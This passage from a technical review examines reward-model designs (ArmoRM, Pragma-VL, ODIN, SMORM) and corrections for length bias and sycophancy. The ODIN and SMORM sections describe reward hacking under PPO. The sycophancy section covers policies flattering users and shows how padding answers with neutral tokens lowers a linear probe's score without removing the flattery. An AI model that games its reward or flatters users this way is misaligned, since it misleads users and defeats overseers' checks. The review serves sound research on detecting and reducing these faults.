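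ArmoRM's backbone came from the Bradley–Terry model in the table. ArmoRM beat that model by 5.4 points, and almost all of the gain came from Chat Hard and Reasoning. On ordinary chat, accuracy fell from 99.4 to 96.9. ArmoRM nearly matched Nemotron, a model more than forty times larger, though this depends partly on the older "prior sets", which count for half as much as the other categories. Without them, Nemotron leads by 92.0 to 90.8.

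Wang and colleagues credit ArmoRM's design and its gate for the gain, but their comparison can't separate the effects of these from the effect of the training data. The heads learned from more than half a million rated examples. The gate learned from a large set of preference pairs, including 80,000 from a dataset of mathematical solutions, which may have helped with Reasoning. The paper doesn't report a comparison with fixed weights on the same 19 heads, which would show what the gate contributes, or with a single new score trained on the same preference pairs, which would show what the heads contribute. It also trains no policy against ArmoRM, so its results can't show whether the verbosity correction or the changing weights would still work when a policy is optimised against them.

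### Do the heads measure what their labels say?

Each head in ArmoRM is named after the ratings it was trained to predict, but it may predict them from something other than the named quality. Some qualities appear in more than one dataset, which allows a simple check. If the labels are right, the HelpSteer helpfulness head should agree more closely with the UltraFeedback helpfulness head than with the HelpSteer correctness head. If it agrees more closely with the correctness head, the heads may be learning the habits of a dataset's raters more than the named quality. The paper does not report this test, but anyone could run it because the released model outputs all 19 scores. Even with accurate labels, the scores would explain a response only in terms of the chosen qualities, a limit that *Sailing by the Stars* (2025), a survey of reward models, also notes.

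Another approach is to trace how the network computes its score, and *reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026) presents a software library for doing this. A reward model's final representation is a sum of contributions from the network's components, chiefly an attention block and a feed-forward block in each of 32 layers. A linear head therefore turns each contribution into a share of the reward. Nadaf grouped RewardBench pairs by whether they test helpfulness, safety, correctness or verbosity, and found the ten components that contributed most for each group. To measure the overlap between two groups, he divided the number of components they shared by the number of distinct components across the two lists.

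For Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2, a single-score model, the overlap was 0.82 to 1.00, meaning that nine or ten out of ten components were shared. For ArmoRM it was 0.43 to 0.67, or about six to eight shared components. Nadaf concludes that the single-score model uses the same components for every quality, while ArmoRM uses different components for different qualities.

I don't think this result can show that ArmoRM's heads are separate. Nadaf analysed all four groups of test pairs using the average of ArmoRM's 19 heads, without the gate, so the direction in the representation was the same for every group. Differences between groups therefore cannot come from the model switching heads. ArmoRM's training also cannot have created specialised components, because the backbone was already frozen. The average direction produced small reward differences (only 0.02 on the correctness pairs), which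 may have made the rankings of components less stable. It would be more informative to trace each head separately, which the library allows, and to run the same analysis on the original Bradley–Terry model.

A component can also contribute a lot without being necessary. For one pair per quality, Nadaf replaced each component's output on the preferred response with its output on the rejected response and measured the change in reward. The size of a component's contribution did not predict the size of this change. The average rank correlation across helpfulness, correctness and safety was −0.26 for Skywork and −0.03 for ArmoRM.

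In *Probing Preference Representations*, Huo, Wang and colleagues (2025) test what information a reward model's representation contains. They freeze the model, attach a new linear classifier and train it to predict a label such as "correct" or "incorrect". If the classifier predicts the label accurately on new responses, the representation contains information about the labeled quality. Their benchmark, MRMBench, covers harmlessness and the five HelpSteer attributes, and no reward model they tested ranked high on all six.

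This method tests ArmoRM's backbone without using its heads. On the harder version of the benchmark, ArmoRM has the same accuracy, to the decimal, as another model, FsfairX-LLaMA-3-RM-v0.1, on all six qualities. FsfairX is probably the Bradley–Terry model whose backbone ArmoRM froze, which would explain the identical results.

On the easier version, two unrelated small models had identical accuracies of 54.5% on harmlessness, 71.7% on helpfulness, 74.5% on correctness and 82.2% on verbosity, most likely because their classifiers gave every response the more common label. ArmoRM scored far higher than this on harmlessness (83.2%), but lower on helpfulness (67.5%), correctness (69.8%) and verbosity (79.3%). The classifiers trained on data with a more even mix of labels, so they may have picked up some information that accuracy alone doesn't show. Still, harmlessness is the only quality for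 which these results clearly show that ArmoRM's backbone holds the information a head would need.

Huo and colleagues also trained ten reward models and used each one to train a policy with PPO. The policies' overall win rates had a correlation of 0.89 with the reward models' accuracy on MRMBench and 0.34 with their accuracy on RewardBench. The reward models differed mainly in size and amount of training data, and increasing either could improve both MRMBench accuracy and the policy. The correlations are uncertain with so few models, but the low one for RewardBench is another reason not to assume that ArmoRM's gain on that benchmark would produce a better policy.

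### Training the heads and the combined score together

ArmoRM fits its heads first and then learns to combine them. *Pragma-VL* (Wen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compares a related two-stage design with joint training, using models that take images and text as input. GPT-4o rated responses for helpfulness and harmlessness from −2 to 2 and assigned each question a pair of weights for the two ratings, from (1, 0) for a harmless question to (0, 1) for an explicitly dangerous one.

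They built three reward models on a backbone with 7 billion parameters. One has a single head for the combined score. The sequential model first learns the two separate scores, then freezes those heads and trains a small network to turn their outputs into a combined score. The parallel model trains the separate heads and a head for the combined score together, with the loss

$$L = -(1-\alpha)\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma(r_w(x,y_c) - r_w(x,y_r))\big] + \alpha\,\mathbb{E}\big[\lVert \mathbf{r}(x,y) - \mathbf{s}\rVert^2\big]$$

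Here r_w is the combined score, **r** contains all three predicted scores, **s** contains their labels, and α balances the comparisons against the ratings. The table gives each model's accuracy on pairs whose labelled scores differ by at least 2.

| Reward model | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single | – | – | 79.1% |
| Sequential | 92.6% | 87.9% | 85.5% |
| Parallel | 94.6% | 92.6% | 96.3% |

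Joint training did not harm the separate scores, even though training on the combined score also updates the backbone that the heads share. Wen and colleagues attribute the sequential model's lower accuracy to errors in the first heads carrying over into the combined score.

The sequential model is also handicapped because its combining network receives the two scores but not the question. For example, a refusal that scores −1 for helpfulness and 1 for harmlessness should get a combined score of −1 if the question is harmless and 1 if it is explicitly dangerous, but the network's inputs are the same in both cases. This would explain why the sequential model trails by 10.8 points on the combined score but by only 2.0 and 4.7 points on the separate scores. The comparison is not a fair test of ArmoRM's design, because ArmoRM's gate does receive the prompt.

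Wen and colleagues also offer a proof that joint training has the lowest error. For sequential training, they assume that the second stage moves parameters away from their best values for the separate scores. But the heads stay frozen during that stage in their actual model, so the proof describes a somewhat different procedure from the one they tested.

The labels raise the same question as ArmoRM's. GPT-4o is instructed to give a harmless answer to a harmless question 0 for harmlessness, and a thoughtful refusal of a dangerous request 2. A head trained on these ratings learns to recognise good refusals as well as the absence of harm, so a developer who relied on its name could easily misread a score of 0.

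Unlike the ArmoRM paper, *Pragma-VL* trains policies, using the parallel model's combined score as the reward for GRPO. On the BeaverTails-V benchmark, a policy trained without the paper's additional stages beat the original Qwen2.5-VL-7B model in 58.5% of decided comparisons on helpfulness and 65.1% on harmlessness. On MM-SafetyBench, which tests resistance to attacks, the share of successful attacks fell from 48.8% to 38.8%, but the policy was slightly less helpful than the original model, with a win rate of 47.8%. GPT-4o judged these results and had also supplied the reward model's labels, so the policy may partly have learned GPT-4o's preferences. The paper doesn't test a GRPO policy trained on the sequential score or on fixed weights, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from letting the weights depend on the question.

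## Removing length from the reward: ODIN and a later test of it

ArmoRM subtracts a verbosity score from heads that are already trained. *ODIN* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) instead addresses length while training the reward model. Its model has one head for quality and one for length, and the developer discards the length head before training the policy.

### Why longer answers score higher

People choosing between two answers tend to pick the longer one. In Chen and colleagues' test pairs from OpenAssistant, a collection of conversations that people wrote and ranked, the preferred response was the longer one 66% of the time. An ordinary Bradley–Terry reward model was right 70.1% of the time, only about four points more than a program that always picked the longer response.

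The Bradley–Terry loss trains the reward model to reproduce this habit. A model that could use only which response was longer would minimise the loss by giving the longer one a reward log(0.66/0.34) ≈ 0.66 higher. A real reward model also uses the content, but length is easy to detect, and a policy can learn to write longer responses without learning more about the subject.

Shen, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Loose lips sink ships*, scored 4,000 responses with a reward model trained on a helpfulness and harmlessness dataset and found that score correlated strongly with length. Singhal and Xu (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, trained policies on a reward that measured only length, and this reproduced most of the improvement of reinforcement learning from human feedback over fine-tuned models. They traced most of the bias to the reward models, which are easily influenced by length patterns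 in the preference data. Policies can also develop a length bias without a reward model, and *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) studies how this happens in DPO.

### One head for quality and one for length

ODIN has two linear heads on one backbone. The quality head gives a score r_Q and the length head gives a score r_L. The sum of the two has to predict which response people preferred:

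$$\mathcal{L}_{rank} = -\log\sigma\big(r_Q(x,y_c)+r_L(x,y_c)-r_Q(x,y_r)-r_L(x,y_r)\big)$$

Without this term, neither head would learn to predict preferences. Because the term applies only to the sum of the heads' outputs, the length head can also account for the part of a preference that comes from length.

Suppose the preferred response scores 0.6 higher on quality in each of two pairs. In the first pair it is also longer, and the length head adds 0.8, for a total gap of 1.4. In the second it is shorter, and the length head subtracts 0.8, for a gap of −0.2. The update scales with the probability that the model assigns to the rejected response, which is 0.20 in the first pair and 0.55 in the second. The quality head's update is therefore nearly three times as large for the pair in which people preferred the shorter response.

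The ranking loss does not determine how to divide the total between the heads, since moving points from one head to the other leaves the sum unchanged. A second term fixes the division. Let L(y) be the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in a response, and ρ the Pearson correlation over the responses in a training batch:

$$\mathcal{L}_{len} = \big|\rho(r_Q, L)\big| - \rho(r_L, L)$$

The first part pushes the quality score's correlation with length towards zero. Without the absolute value, training could keep lowering the loss by making the quality head score short answers higher. The second part lowers the loss as the length score's correlation with length increases. When the loss reaches its minimum of −1, the length score rises in a straight line with length, and the quality score has no linear relation to length.

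Correlations in one batch are noisy, and a policy will later produce responses unlike those in any batch. The third term therefore acts on the weights of the heads, w_Q and w_L, which do not depend on the batch:

$$\mathcal{L}_{orth} = |w_Q \cdot w_L|$$

This term is zero when the two weight vectors are at right angles, and it discourages the heads from using the same direction in the backbone's representation. Even with the vectors at right angles, the two scores still correlate if responses that score high in one direction usually score high in the other.

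A quality head with all its weights at zero would satisfy both of these extra terms and be useless. To prevent this, Chen and colleagues apply weight normalisation, which handles the direction of a head's weights separately from their size. The full loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{rank} + \lambda_{len}\big[\mathcal{L}_{len}(y_c) + \mathcal{L}_{len}(y_r)\big] + \lambda_{orth}\,\mathcal{L}_{orth}$$

They set both λ constants to 1. The second head adds almost no computation, and the policy's training has no new settings to tune.

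### Comparing policies of the same length

Chen and colleagues started every reward model and policy from Vicuna-7B, an open chat model. They trained the reward models on 22,065 OpenAssistant examples and the policies on 7,494 prompts from the same collection. They used PPO for half of the study and ReMax for the other half. ReMax is a simpler algorithm that replaces PPO's value function with the reward of the current policy's most likely response.

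ODIN first examines how much careful tuning can achieve with a plain reward model. Its PPO experiments vary the learning rate, the KL penalty, the limit on each update, how much old responses are reused, and reward clipping, which cuts off rewards above or below a threshold. The completed runs cover most of the 324 combinations in the full grid. One run took about 11 hours on eight GPUs.

GPT-4 compared each policy's responses to 300 open-ended prompts with Vicuna's, in both orders, and they computed

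$$\text{Win score} = 50 + 100 \times \frac{\text{wins} - \text{losses}}{\text{prompts}}$$

A policy with 150 wins, 90 losses and 60 ties would have a win score of 70. GPT-4 tends to favour long answers, so the win score alone can't show whether a policy improved or only became wordier. ODIN therefore plots win score against average length and compares the methods' Pareto fronts. A better method gets a higher win score at the same length.

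Tuning helped, but gave no simple recipe. A stronger KL penalty limited the growth in length and also lowered the win score, because the policy stayed closer to Vicuna. Smaller PPO updates raised the front by about 2.5 points, but the pattern became irregular once they added reward clipping. Reusing more old responses, which they had expected to limit reward hacking, made the responses longer. Some clipping thresholds improved the results, while too tight a threshold stopped ReMax from learning. (With 300 prompts, the standard error of a single win score can be as large as 5.8 points, so the smaller of these differences are uncertain.)

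The most direct remedy is a length penalty, which replaces the reward r with

$$r - \alpha L(y)$$

With α = 0.001, the largest value they tried, an extra 100 tokens lowers the reward by 0.1 points. The penalty raised the front for both algorithms, but by less than ODIN did. Chen and colleagues point out that the right α depends on how reward and length vary together, which changes as the policy changes. They ran fewer experiments with the penalty than with the other methods, and matched the remaining settings to keep the comparison fair.

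ODIN's front was above the plain reward model's under both algorithms at average lengths of 210 tokens or more (Vicuna's own average is 220). The plain model had the advantage of a larger search, and its front included the best runs with clipping and length penalties.

Eight college students then compared ODIN's policies with policies trained on the plain reward model plus a length penalty. The researchers paired policies with similar average response lengths, close to 220, 238 and 265 tokens, and used 60 prompts at each length with at least three ratings per sample. The students preferred ODIN's policies at all three lengths, by a larger margin at the longer ones. The study is small, and the students were told to value brevity, but ODIN's policies could not win simply by writing less because the average lengths were similar.

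Scores on standard benchmarks changed little. When the trained policies' responses averaged 230 tokens, accuracy on TruthfulQA was 34.6% with ODIN and 33.9% with the plain model, up from 32.7% for Vicuna. Scores for general knowledge, reasoning and reading stayed within one point of Vicuna's. Chen and colleagues write that ODIN could do better at every length, but at 260 tokens the plain model was slightly ahead on two of the four benchmarks.

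### What a correlation of −0.03 leaves in place

| Reward model | Correlation with length | Accuracy, all pairs | Accuracy, preferred response longer | Accuracy, preferred response shorter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.451 | 70.1% | 86.8% | 39.3% |
| ODIN | −0.03 | 69.2% | 82.4% | 45.4% |

The correlation almost disappeared, but accuracy fell by 0.9 points. Two rank correlations, which training did not target directly, were also close to zero, at 0.008 and 0.006.

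The last two columns show that when people preferred the shorter response, ODIN still scored the longer one higher more than half of the time. Since people preferred the longer response in 66% of pairs, the accuracies in these columns imply that ODIN scored the longer response higher in about 73% of all pairs, compared with 78% for the plain model. A reward model that was right 69% of the time whichever response was longer would score the longer one higher in 56% of pairs. Part of the gap between 73% and 56% may not come from a bias toward length, because the pairs in which people preferred the shorter response may be harder to judge. Even so, ODIN's preference for the longer of two answers to the same question fell much less than the correlation suggests.

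The way ODIN computes the correlation could explain this. Each training batch mixes responses to different prompts, and the loss treats preferred and rejected responses separately. In this invented example, the correlation between length and quality score is exactly zero in both columns:

| Prompt | Preferred response | Rejected response |
|---|---|---|
| First | 100 tokens, score 2 | 50 tokens, score 1 |
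| Second | 200 tokens, score 1 | 150 tokens, score 0 |
| Third | 300 tokens, score 2 | 250 tokens, score 1 |

For every prompt, however, the response with 50 more tokens earns an extra point. A policy learns from differences between responses to the same prompt, so this reward would teach it to write more. The ranking loss depends only on score differences, so it doesn't prevent this. The paper does not report ODIN's correlation within each prompt, which would show whether this happened.

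Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, found a gap of this kind in a different correction, which fits a curve to the relation between reward and length after training and removes that trend from the reward. Across all responses to the AlpacaEval prompts, the average absolute correlation between reward and length for five reward models fell from 0.316 to 0.037. Among responses to the same prompt, the four strongest models' rewards now correlated negatively with length, and three of these correlations were larger in absolute value than before the correction. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, all five models had positive correlations within prompts.

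Scores can also depend non-linearly on length even when the correlation between them is zero. If responses of 100, 200 and 300 tokens score 1, 2 and 1, length and score have no correlation, but a policy would still learn to aim for 200 tokens whatever the question. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (Zhao, Cai and Zhu, 2025) therefore trains an ordinary reward model, fits a small model to the non-linear relation between the reward model's scores and length, and uses that relation to correct the reward model.

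### When a question needs a long answer

When asked to prove that 3 + 5 = 9, a policy trained with ODIN replied in 18 tokens that this was incorrect and that the sum is 8. A policy trained on the plain reward model with a length penalty gave the same correction but padded its reply to 69 tokens, adding that this was a basic fact, that it was glad to help and that the user should feel free to ask more.

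Some responses, such as proofs or instructions for rewiring a lamp, need to be long. A fixed length penalty subtracts the same amount of reward for each token, so it will shorten a safety warning as readily as a pleasantry. ODIN has no per-token penalty, but its quality head still loses some information about quality if complete answers are longer on average.

How much ODIN loses by discarding its length head depends on the dataset. In HelpSteer2, the ratings for helpfulness and verbosity hardly correlate, so a length head would absorb little. OpenAssistant's 66% could reflect lazy ranking, more complete long answers, or both. It is impossible to tell which from the preference labels, and ODIN assigns whatever correlates with length to the head it discards. Making the length score's weight depend on the prompt, as ArmoRM's gate does for its heads, would be more flexible but would give the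 policy a length reward to exploit on some prompts.

Shortening answers can also change more than their length. Lamparth and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with GRPO and subtracted λ points of reward for every 100 tokens. They ran four random seeds for each value of λ.

| Measure | No penalty | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean length (tokens) | 204 | 170 |
| Stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
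| How well confidence separates right from wrong answers | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA, written answers | 0.56 | 0.41 |

The third measure is 1 when every right answer has a higher stated confidence than every wrong one, and 0.5 when confidence is no guide to which answers are right. Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, did not change. Without the penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed at the original model's level, so the penalty caused the decline.

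Lamparth and colleagues call this reward bias substitution. Hedges take up tokens, and reward models tend to score them lower anyway, so a policy trained to be brief may drop them first. This explains the rise in confidence better than it explains the large fall in accuracy, which may have more to do with answers that leave out useful intermediate steps. The experiment tests an explicit length penalty with one small model, so it doesn't show that ODIN has the same effect. Chen and colleagues did not measure confidence, and neither did any of the 30 works on correcting reward models that Lamparth and colleagues surveyed, so the effect hasn't been ruled out.

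They also prove that scores on a fixed set of test responses cannot by themselves show whether a correction will work in training. They keep the reward model, the correction, the true reward and the test responses the same, so the scores stay the same, and change only the policy at the start of training. Depending on that policy, the correction can succeed, shift the bias to another trait or remove real quality. ODIN's correlation of −0.03 is a score of this kind, computed on fixed responses. Its win scores and human ratings are better evidence because they come from trained policies.

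### ODIN on unfamiliar prompts

In the original experiment, the reward model's training data and the policy's training prompts came from the same collection. Zhang and colleagues tested ODIN on prompts from a different source. They trained reward models on the Skywork preference dataset, which has about 80,000 pairs. They then trained policies on 20,000 prompts from another dataset, Unified-Feedback, and evaluated them on 1,000 more. The policies and reward models all started from gemma-2B-it, a small model from Google. The gold reward model had 7 billion parameters and was trained on preferences from Unified-Feedback.

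Zhang and colleagues increased n from 1 to 405 in best-of-n sampling, which corresponds to a KL distance of up to 5, and ODIN's gold score rose modestly. Under PPO, the gold score fell even though the policy earned more reward from ODIN itself. They conclude that treating length as the only bias is not enough to prevent reward hacking.

Best-of-n only selects from the original policy's responses, whereas PPO can move the policy towards responses it would almost never have written. Zhang and colleagues also set the KL penalty to zero, so the objective didn't penalize moving away from the original policy. Chen and colleagues always used a KL penalty with ODIN, along with a larger model and familiar prompts. Because the new test changed several conditions at once, the fall in the gold score can't be attributed to unfamiliar prompts alone.

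The gold reward might have a length bias, in which case ODIN's policy would score lower for being concise. Zhang and colleagues don't report response lengths that would settle this, but one of their results is evidence against such a bias. A policy trained on the plain reward model became more verbose and more complex, according to their attribute heads, while its helpfulness, correctness and coherence fell. This policy did not get high gold reward scores, so the gold reward can't depend on length alone.

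Model size may also matter. With a 7-billion-parameter Mistral backbone, even the plain reward model showed no clear reward hacking on the unfamiliar prompts. That experiment did not include ODIN as a baseline.

### Attribute heads that train the backbone

Zhang and colleagues use extra heads to add information to the reward model, whereas ODIN uses its length head to remove length from the quality score. Their joint model, SMORM, has one head for overall preference and a set of heads for the five HelpSteer2 ratings. Its loss adds a Bradley–Terry term to a squared-error term, much like that of Pragma-VL's parallel model. Training the attribute heads makes the backbone represent correctness, coherence and the other rated qualities, and Zhang and colleagues hope the overall head will use that information. The preference data and HelpSteer2 need not contain the same responses. For the test on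 unfamiliar prompts, however, Zhang and colleagues kept only HelpSteer2 responses that were also in the preference data, so that SMORM had additional labels but no additional text.

In that test, SMORM had the highest gold score of all the methods, both with best-of-n and under PPO. Using the overall head alone did about as well as averaging its score with the attribute scores. A developer could therefore discard the attribute heads after training and run the model with the same compute as a single-score model.

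In this test, adding a weak, separately trained attribute model to a single-score model made best-of-n worse than using the single-score model alone. The pair still beat ODIN in both best-of-n and PPO, so the single-score model alone must also have beaten ODIN in best-of-n. Under PPO, the pair's gold score rose steadily. A similar attribute model, trained only on HelpSteer2, scored 55.8 on RewardBench, where guessing gives 50. Even a poor second model can be useful under PPO if its errors differ from the first model's, because the policy then has to find responses that both models overrate.

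Joint training improved both kinds of head. The table gives RewardBench scores for models that learned from 40,000 preference pairs, HelpSteer2 ratings or both.

| Backbone | Overall head, trained alone | Overall head, joint | Attribute heads, trained alone | Attribute heads, joint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gemma-2B-it | 64.2 | 71.0 | 55.8 | 65.4 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 68.5 | 77.8 | 66.0 | 79.9 |

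An 8-billion-parameter version of SMORM with a gate scored 90.4, the same as ArmoRM in the paper's comparison. Its attribute heads learned from 20,000 rated responses, compared with 585,400 for ArmoRM's. Good ratings are expensive, so needing fewer of them may be SMORM's most practical benefit.

The attribute scores in the table come from averaging all five heads and checking which response ranks higher. A head could raise these scores by moving towards overall preference and away from the quality it is named for. Zhang and colleagues' analysis of RM-Bench gives some reason for concern. The verbosity head scored the concise answer higher than the detailed one, by 0.33 when the concise answer was correct and by 0.30 when the detailed answer was correct. Either the researchers reversed the sign so that verbosity counts as a penalty, or the head had learned roughly the opposite of its label.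 In the attribute model trained alone, the average difference was only 0.05 in both cases, so its verbosity head hardly responded to length.

SMORM doesn't stop answers from growing, either. When Zhang and colleagues trained a policy with its overall head, all five attribute scores rose, including verbosity. In a separate test on familiar prompts, GPT-4o preferred this kind of policy to one trained on a plain reward model in 75.7% of 500 comparisons, and the other in 23.8%. GPT-4o was told to consider the level of detail, so longer answers may account for part of the margin. The tests don't include a SMORM model with only a helpfulness rating, so they can't show whether the benefit comes from having several attributes or from adding regression on ratings of any kind.

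### What the theorem assumes

To explain why the overall head is enough, Zhang and colleagues point to their theorem about a lower bound on the average attribute score. Let r_s be the overall score and r_m the average of the K attribute scores. For every prompt and response,

$$r_m(x,y) \ge c\, r_s(x,y) - \varepsilon$$

where c and ε are constants that do not depend on the response.

The theorem assumes that the representations are limited in size and vary in every direction, and that both heads have reached their best possible weights. Its main assumption is that attributes correlate positively with preference. In terms of the model's own scores, this means that the average gap between chosen and rejected responses, summed over all attributes, must not be negative. The constant c is the mean of these attribute gaps divided by the average gap in the overall score.

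For example, suppose chosen responses score higher by 0.4 on helpfulness, 0.4 on correctness, 0.1 on coherence, and 0.05 each on complexity and verbosity. The mean of these gaps is 0.2. If the overall score has an average gap of 0.8, c is 0.25, and a response with an overall score of 2 has an average attribute score of at least 0.5 − ε.

Now suppose people preferred short, simple answers, and the gaps were 0.2, 0.2, 0, −0.3 and −0.3. The total is −0.2, so the assumption fails even though the chosen answers are more helpful and more correct. It fails because the theorem's total includes verbosity as a quality like any other. The assumption is therefore most doubtful for preference data designed to discourage padding. It could also fail on dangerous requests, where people prefer a refusal that rates low on helpfulness and detail.

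The guarantee is weak even when the assumption holds. If ε were 1 in the first example, the minimum would be −0.5, which most responses would probably exceed anyway. Zhang and colleagues do not estimate ε, and it is large under their formula when the representation hardly varies in some direction, as is common in networks with thousands of dimensions. The minimum also applies only to the average, so high verbosity can make up for low correctness. The proof replaces the Bradley–Terry loss with a squared error on the grounds that both give weights in the same direction, which is true only under further conditions on the data.

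Most importantly for reward hacking, r_m averages the heads' predicted scores, so the inequality still holds if a policy produces a false answer that the overall and correctness heads both score highly. The gold scores under PPO are therefore better evidence for SMORM than the theorem is, though they come from one gold model and a few small policies.

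## Subtracting a sycophancy score from the reward

ODIN's length head had an exact quantity to learn because a program can count the words in a response. Sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with a user at the expense of accuracy, is harder to measure. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) defines it as agreement with a false stance that the prompt implies. Under this definition, "You're right" is sycophantic in reply to "2 + 2 = 5" but not in reply to "2 + 2 = 4", so a scorer has to know whether the stance is false as well as whether the response agrees with it.

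Papadatos and Freedman (2024), in *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*, trained a small classifier to recognise sycophancy from the reward model's activations, which are the numbers each layer computes as the model processes a text. They then subtracted the classifier's output from the reward.

### Training the probe

The classifier is a linear probe, a single layer that computes a weighted sum of the activations a:

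$$S = w \cdot a + b, \qquad P(\text{sycophantic}) = \sigma(S)$$

Training adjusts w and b but not the reward model. Afterwards, Papadatos and Freedman drop the σ and use S as the sycophancy score. Positive scores indicate sycophancy, and each extra point multiplies its estimated odds by about 2.7.

The probe learned from four small sets of labelled responses, 398 in total.

| Training set | Responses | Sycophantic | Not sycophantic |
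|---|---|---|---|
| Survey questions about language research | 100 | Agrees with the user's opinion | Disagrees |
| Film reviews labelled positive or negative | 100 | Repeats the user's mistake | Gives the correct label |
| Open questions | 106 | Humours the user | Gives an honest answer |
| Comments on poems | 92 | Praises or criticises to match the user's opinion | Gives neutral feedback |

A probe trained only on the survey questions treated any agreement as sycophancy, even agreement that the Earth is round. The film reviews correct this by adding examples in which the user is right. Papadatos and Freedman kept only reviews that a Llama 2 model could classify confidently on its own, because they count a wrong answer as sycophantic only if the model could otherwise have answered correctly.

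They trained a probe on each layer and chose layer 16, where accuracy on held-out responses was 94%. The held-out fifth contains about 80 responses, so the probe made roughly five errors. The accuracy may be slightly overstated because they also used it to choose the layer. On average, sycophantic answers scored 2.9 points higher than the others on political questions from a source outside the training data, and 3.2 points higher on comments about new poems.

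### Choosing the coefficient

The surrogate reward for a prompt and response t is

$$\hat R(t) = R(t) - \lambda S(t)$$

Papadatos and Freedman set λ so that the penalty would vary less than the original reward. For each poem in a calibration set, the open chat model OpenChat-3.5 wrote 32 comments in reply to a prompt that gave no opinion of the poem. They computed the standard deviation of each score over the 32 comments, averaged it over the poems and solved

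$$\lambda\,\sigma_S = 0.75\,\sigma_R$$

If rewards have an average standard deviation of 2.0 and sycophancy scores one of 0.5, λ is 3.

This rule limits how much of the original reward a developer gives up. If R and S are uncorrelated, the surrogate has a correlation of 1/√(1 + 0.75²) = 0.8 with the original reward. With normally distributed scores, best-of-n on the surrogate would then raise R by 80% as much as best-of-n on R itself. If the reward model gives sycophantic responses higher scores, so that R and S have a correlation of 0.3, the share falls to 73%. The calibration prompts contain no user opinions to agree with, so sycophancy scores may vary more on prompts that do. The penalty would then have more weight than intended.

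### Results with best-of-n

In the test, OpenChat-3.5 comments on each poem three times, once after the user claims to like it, once after the user claims to dislike it, and once with no stated opinion. GPT-4 then judges whether each of the first two comments is more positive than the third. The positivity gap is the share of poems for which the first comment is more positive than the third, minus the share for which the second is. A model that ignores the user's opinion has a gap near zero. Starling-LM, a version of OpenChat-3.5 that its developers trained further with reinforcement learning, had shares of 70% and 7%, a gap of 63 points.

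In a trial on 20 poems, swapping the order of the two comments changed GPT-4's verdict 17.5% of the time, so Papadatos and Freedman ran every comparison in both orders and averaged the results.

They then selected the best of up to 32 comments with each reward. On 300 poems, UltraRM, a 13-billion-parameter reward model trained on human and synthetic preferences, widened the gap as the number of comments rose, while the surrogate reward narrowed it. On 100 poems, Starling-RM, a 7-billion-parameter model trained only on synthetic preferences, narrowed the gap even without the penalty, and adding the penalty narrowed it faster. Reward models evidently differ in how they score flattery, so a developer should measure this tendency before correcting it.

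Papadatos and Freedman did not measure the general quality of the selected comments, such as how useful or accurate they were, and they leave the trade-off between control and performance to future work. The positivity gap does not measure quality either. If every selected comment were bland and took no position, the gap would close without the feedback becoming more honest. The probe may give such comments low sycophancy scores because it learned from poem comments in which neutral feedback was the honest alternative.

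They also trained no policy with reinforcement learning, and best-of-32 has a KL distance of only 2.5 from the original model.

### Does the penalty reduce the trait or change the wording?

Subtracting the sycophancy score from the reward favors any response that scores low. Some responses will score low because they are honest, and others because they avoid the words and phrases that the probe associates with flattery.

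One such trick is easy: adding neutral text to a flattering answer. For open-ended responses, the probe's input is the average of the activations over all tokens. Because the probe is linear, its score for that average is the average of its scores for the individual tokens. Suppose a comment has 40 flattering tokens that score 6 each and 60 neutral tokens that score 0, for an average of 2.4. Adding another 100 neutral tokens would halve the score to 1.2 without removing any of the flattery.

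As evidence that the probe measures the right thing, Papadatos and Freedman show its token scores for one answer about whether to stick to one's values. The lowest scores fall on "true to your values", "authenticity" and "integrity". A probe that only responds to words about virtue would produce the same pattern.

Several checks could separate the two explanations:

| Check | Result if the probe tracks the trait | Result if it tracks wording | Did Papadatos and Freedman run it? |
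|---|---|---|---|
| Rewrite flattering answers in plain language | Scores stay high | Scores fall | No |
| Keep the answer and change whether the user is right | Scores rise when the user is wrong | Scores stay the same | Partly, with held-out film reviews |
| Optimise against the probe, then have a separate judge test new kinds of sycophancy | Sycophancy falls on the new tasks | It falls only on familiar tasks | Only on new poems, a task from the probe's training |
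| Train a policy and compare its probe scores with human labels | Both fall | Only the probe scores fall | No |

GPT-4 had no access to the probe, so the GPT-4 comparisons show that behaviour changed, but not whether the same penalty would stop a model from accepting a wrong proof or repeating a user's factual error.

A single score may also be too coarse. *Gotta Catch them all* (2026) finds several modes of sycophancy, including conflict avoidance and approval-seeking, that can produce similar text but have separable internal representations. These representations share a direction that a probe could detect, but differ in smaller components that the probe could miss.

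*Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) compares two ways to penalise sycophancy during DPO. Penalising individual answers did not help. Very few training examples looked sycophantic on their own, so the model probably learned the trait from the dataset as a whole. Penalising the model's reliance on an internal sycophancy direction stopped the trait from increasing and preserved the benefits of DPO, although a newly fitted probe could still detect sycophancy afterwards. The result suggests that scoring answers one at a time can miss the cause of sycophancy, but it doesn't rule out penalising answers that a policy generates itself, because DPO trains on fixed pairs.

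### Editing the reward head instead

A developer can also reduce the reward model's own preference for sycophancy. *BIASREDUCER* (Shuang Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) does this by changing only the reward head. The method covers seven attributes: length, verbosity, formatting, emoji and exclamation marks, confidence, hedging and sycophancy.

The method first needs a score z for each attribute. Liu and colleagues train an encoder on the differences between preferred and rejected responses in 53,678 pairs and assign one of its outputs to each attribute. They use simple text measurements to train each output to track its attribute. For most attributes, including sycophancy, they also use rewrites that add or remove the attribute to set whether a higher score means more or less of it. On held-out pairs, the outputs had an average correlation of 0.55 with the measurements, so they capture the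 attributes only roughly.

The covariance between a response's representation h and the attribute score gives a direction C. The method then removes part of the reward head w along that direction:

$$w' = w - \lambda\,\frac{w \cdot C}{C \cdot C}\,C$$

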